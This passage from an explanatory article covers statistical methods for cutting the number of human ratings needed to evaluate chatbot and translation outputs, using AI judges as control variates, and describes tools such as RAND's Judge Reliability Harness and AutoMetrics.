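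A metric that isn't accurate enough to replace raters can still reduce the number of ratings a team needs. Suppose the shop's bot has written 10,000 answers. People rate a random 200 of them from 1 to 5, and the average is 3.60. An AI judge scores all 10,000, giving the 200 rated answers an average of 70 and the full set an average of 66. The sample probably contains slightly better answers than usual, so the shop should lower its estimate:

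estimate = average rating − λ × (judge's average on the sample − judge's average on all answers)

The number λ sets how much a one-point difference in the judge's score changes the estimate. If λ is 0.03, the estimate is 3.60 − 0.03 × (70 − 66) = 3.48.

If a judge gives every answer 20 points too many, this estimate doesn't change, because the extra points cancel in the subtraction. The judge only has to score better answers differently from worse ones. Even a metric that correlates negatively with human ratings works, since λ becomes negative too.

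The best λ makes the estimate vary as little as possible from sample to sample. Let s be the standard deviation of the human ratings, t that of the judge's scores, and r their Pearson correlation. When the judge has scored far more answers than people have rated, the variance of the estimate from n ratings is:

(s² − 2λrst + λ²t²) / n

The variance is smallest when λ = rs/t, where it equals s²(1 − r²)/n. Ratings alone would give s²/n, so matching the smaller variance without the metric would take 1/(1 − r²) times as many ratings. If the shop has s = 1, t = 20 and r = 0.6, the best λ is 0.03, and its 200 ratings with the metric are as precise as about 310 without it.

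| Correlation | Value of each rating | Share of ratings saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |

The gain is small unless the correlation is high. Tiwari's judges would have made each rating worth only 1.08 and 1.13 ratings. The gain also shrinks when there are few unrated answers to score. With 200 rated answers and 800 unrated ones, a correlation of 0.8 makes each rating worth about 2.0 ratings, compared with 2.8 when there are far more unrated answers.

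Chaganty and colleagues applied this approach to the evaluation of language systems in 2018. Prediction-powered inference, a newer framework, extends it to predictions from any model, including an AI judge, and provides confidence intervals. Researchers have since adapted the framework to win rates, which AlpacaEval publishes, and Bradley–Terry scores, which Arena publishes.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used it to compare two translation systems. For each source text, they calculated the differences between the two systems' human ratings and between their metric scores. The share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between these differences. That correlation can be much lower than the correlation over all answers, because a metric that only tracks how difficult a text is gives both systems similar scores, which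 cancel out when subtracted.

Gao and colleagues propose ranking metrics by this saving, averaged over all pairs of systems. A team using a metric with a saving of 0.4 could reach an equally precise conclusion with about 40% fewer rated texts. In their tests on six WMT datasets, this ranking was more stable than rankings based on existing measures of agreement. They also provide a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution for use with small samples, where the usual confidence intervals can be wrong.

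The method only works if the rated answers are a fair sample of the full set. If the shop rated only last year's answers and applied the correction to a new bot, the relationship between scores and ratings might have changed. The method also corrects the judge's scores towards human ratings, so it preserves any preference the raters have for an assertive tone. And because it estimates averages, it doesn't make the judge's score for a single answer more reliable.

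### Tools for building and testing judges

RAND, a US research organisation, has released software that automates some of the checks on AI judges. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe how it takes a judge and its rubric and generates tests of situations in which the judge may grade unreliably. They argue that developers need more reliable graders rather than more complex ones. Such tests can be cheap enough to repeat after every change to a judge's prompt, but a judge that passes them could still apply different standards from the people it replaces.

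Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, start from human ratings and build a metric to match them. Their software needs fewer than 100 ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs up or down. It works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes criteria for the task and turns them into 17 AI judges.
2. The software searches these judges and a library of 48 existing metrics for the most relevant ones.
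3. A regression finds which of them best predict the ratings and combines those into one score.
4. A report lists the chosen metrics and their weights, so that people can see what the score rewards.

The AutoMetrics paper measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that the metric and people order the same way minus the share they order differently. Without ties, a τ of 0.32 means they agree on 66% of pairs. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics had a higher average τ than every alternative on all five tasks. For product descriptions it scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a single judge with an ordinary prompt. That is an improvement of about 40%, though the paper's text says 33.4%. On chatbot answers the gain was tiny, from 0.334 to 0.342.

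Ryan and colleagues also damaged some answers on purpose and reworded others without changing their quality. Sensitivity is the share of damaged answers that score lower than the originals. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score after harmless rewording. A useful metric needs both, because one that gives every answer the same score has perfect stability and no sensitivity. But a language model devised the damage, so these tests may miss faults that language models tend to overlook.

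The method can also fail. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, AutoMetrics scored −0.03 on travel plans, while a single ordinary judge scored 0.20. That dataset has only 72 rated plans, and both results varied widely between runs. A team with so few ratings would still have to keep some out of the regression to test the result.
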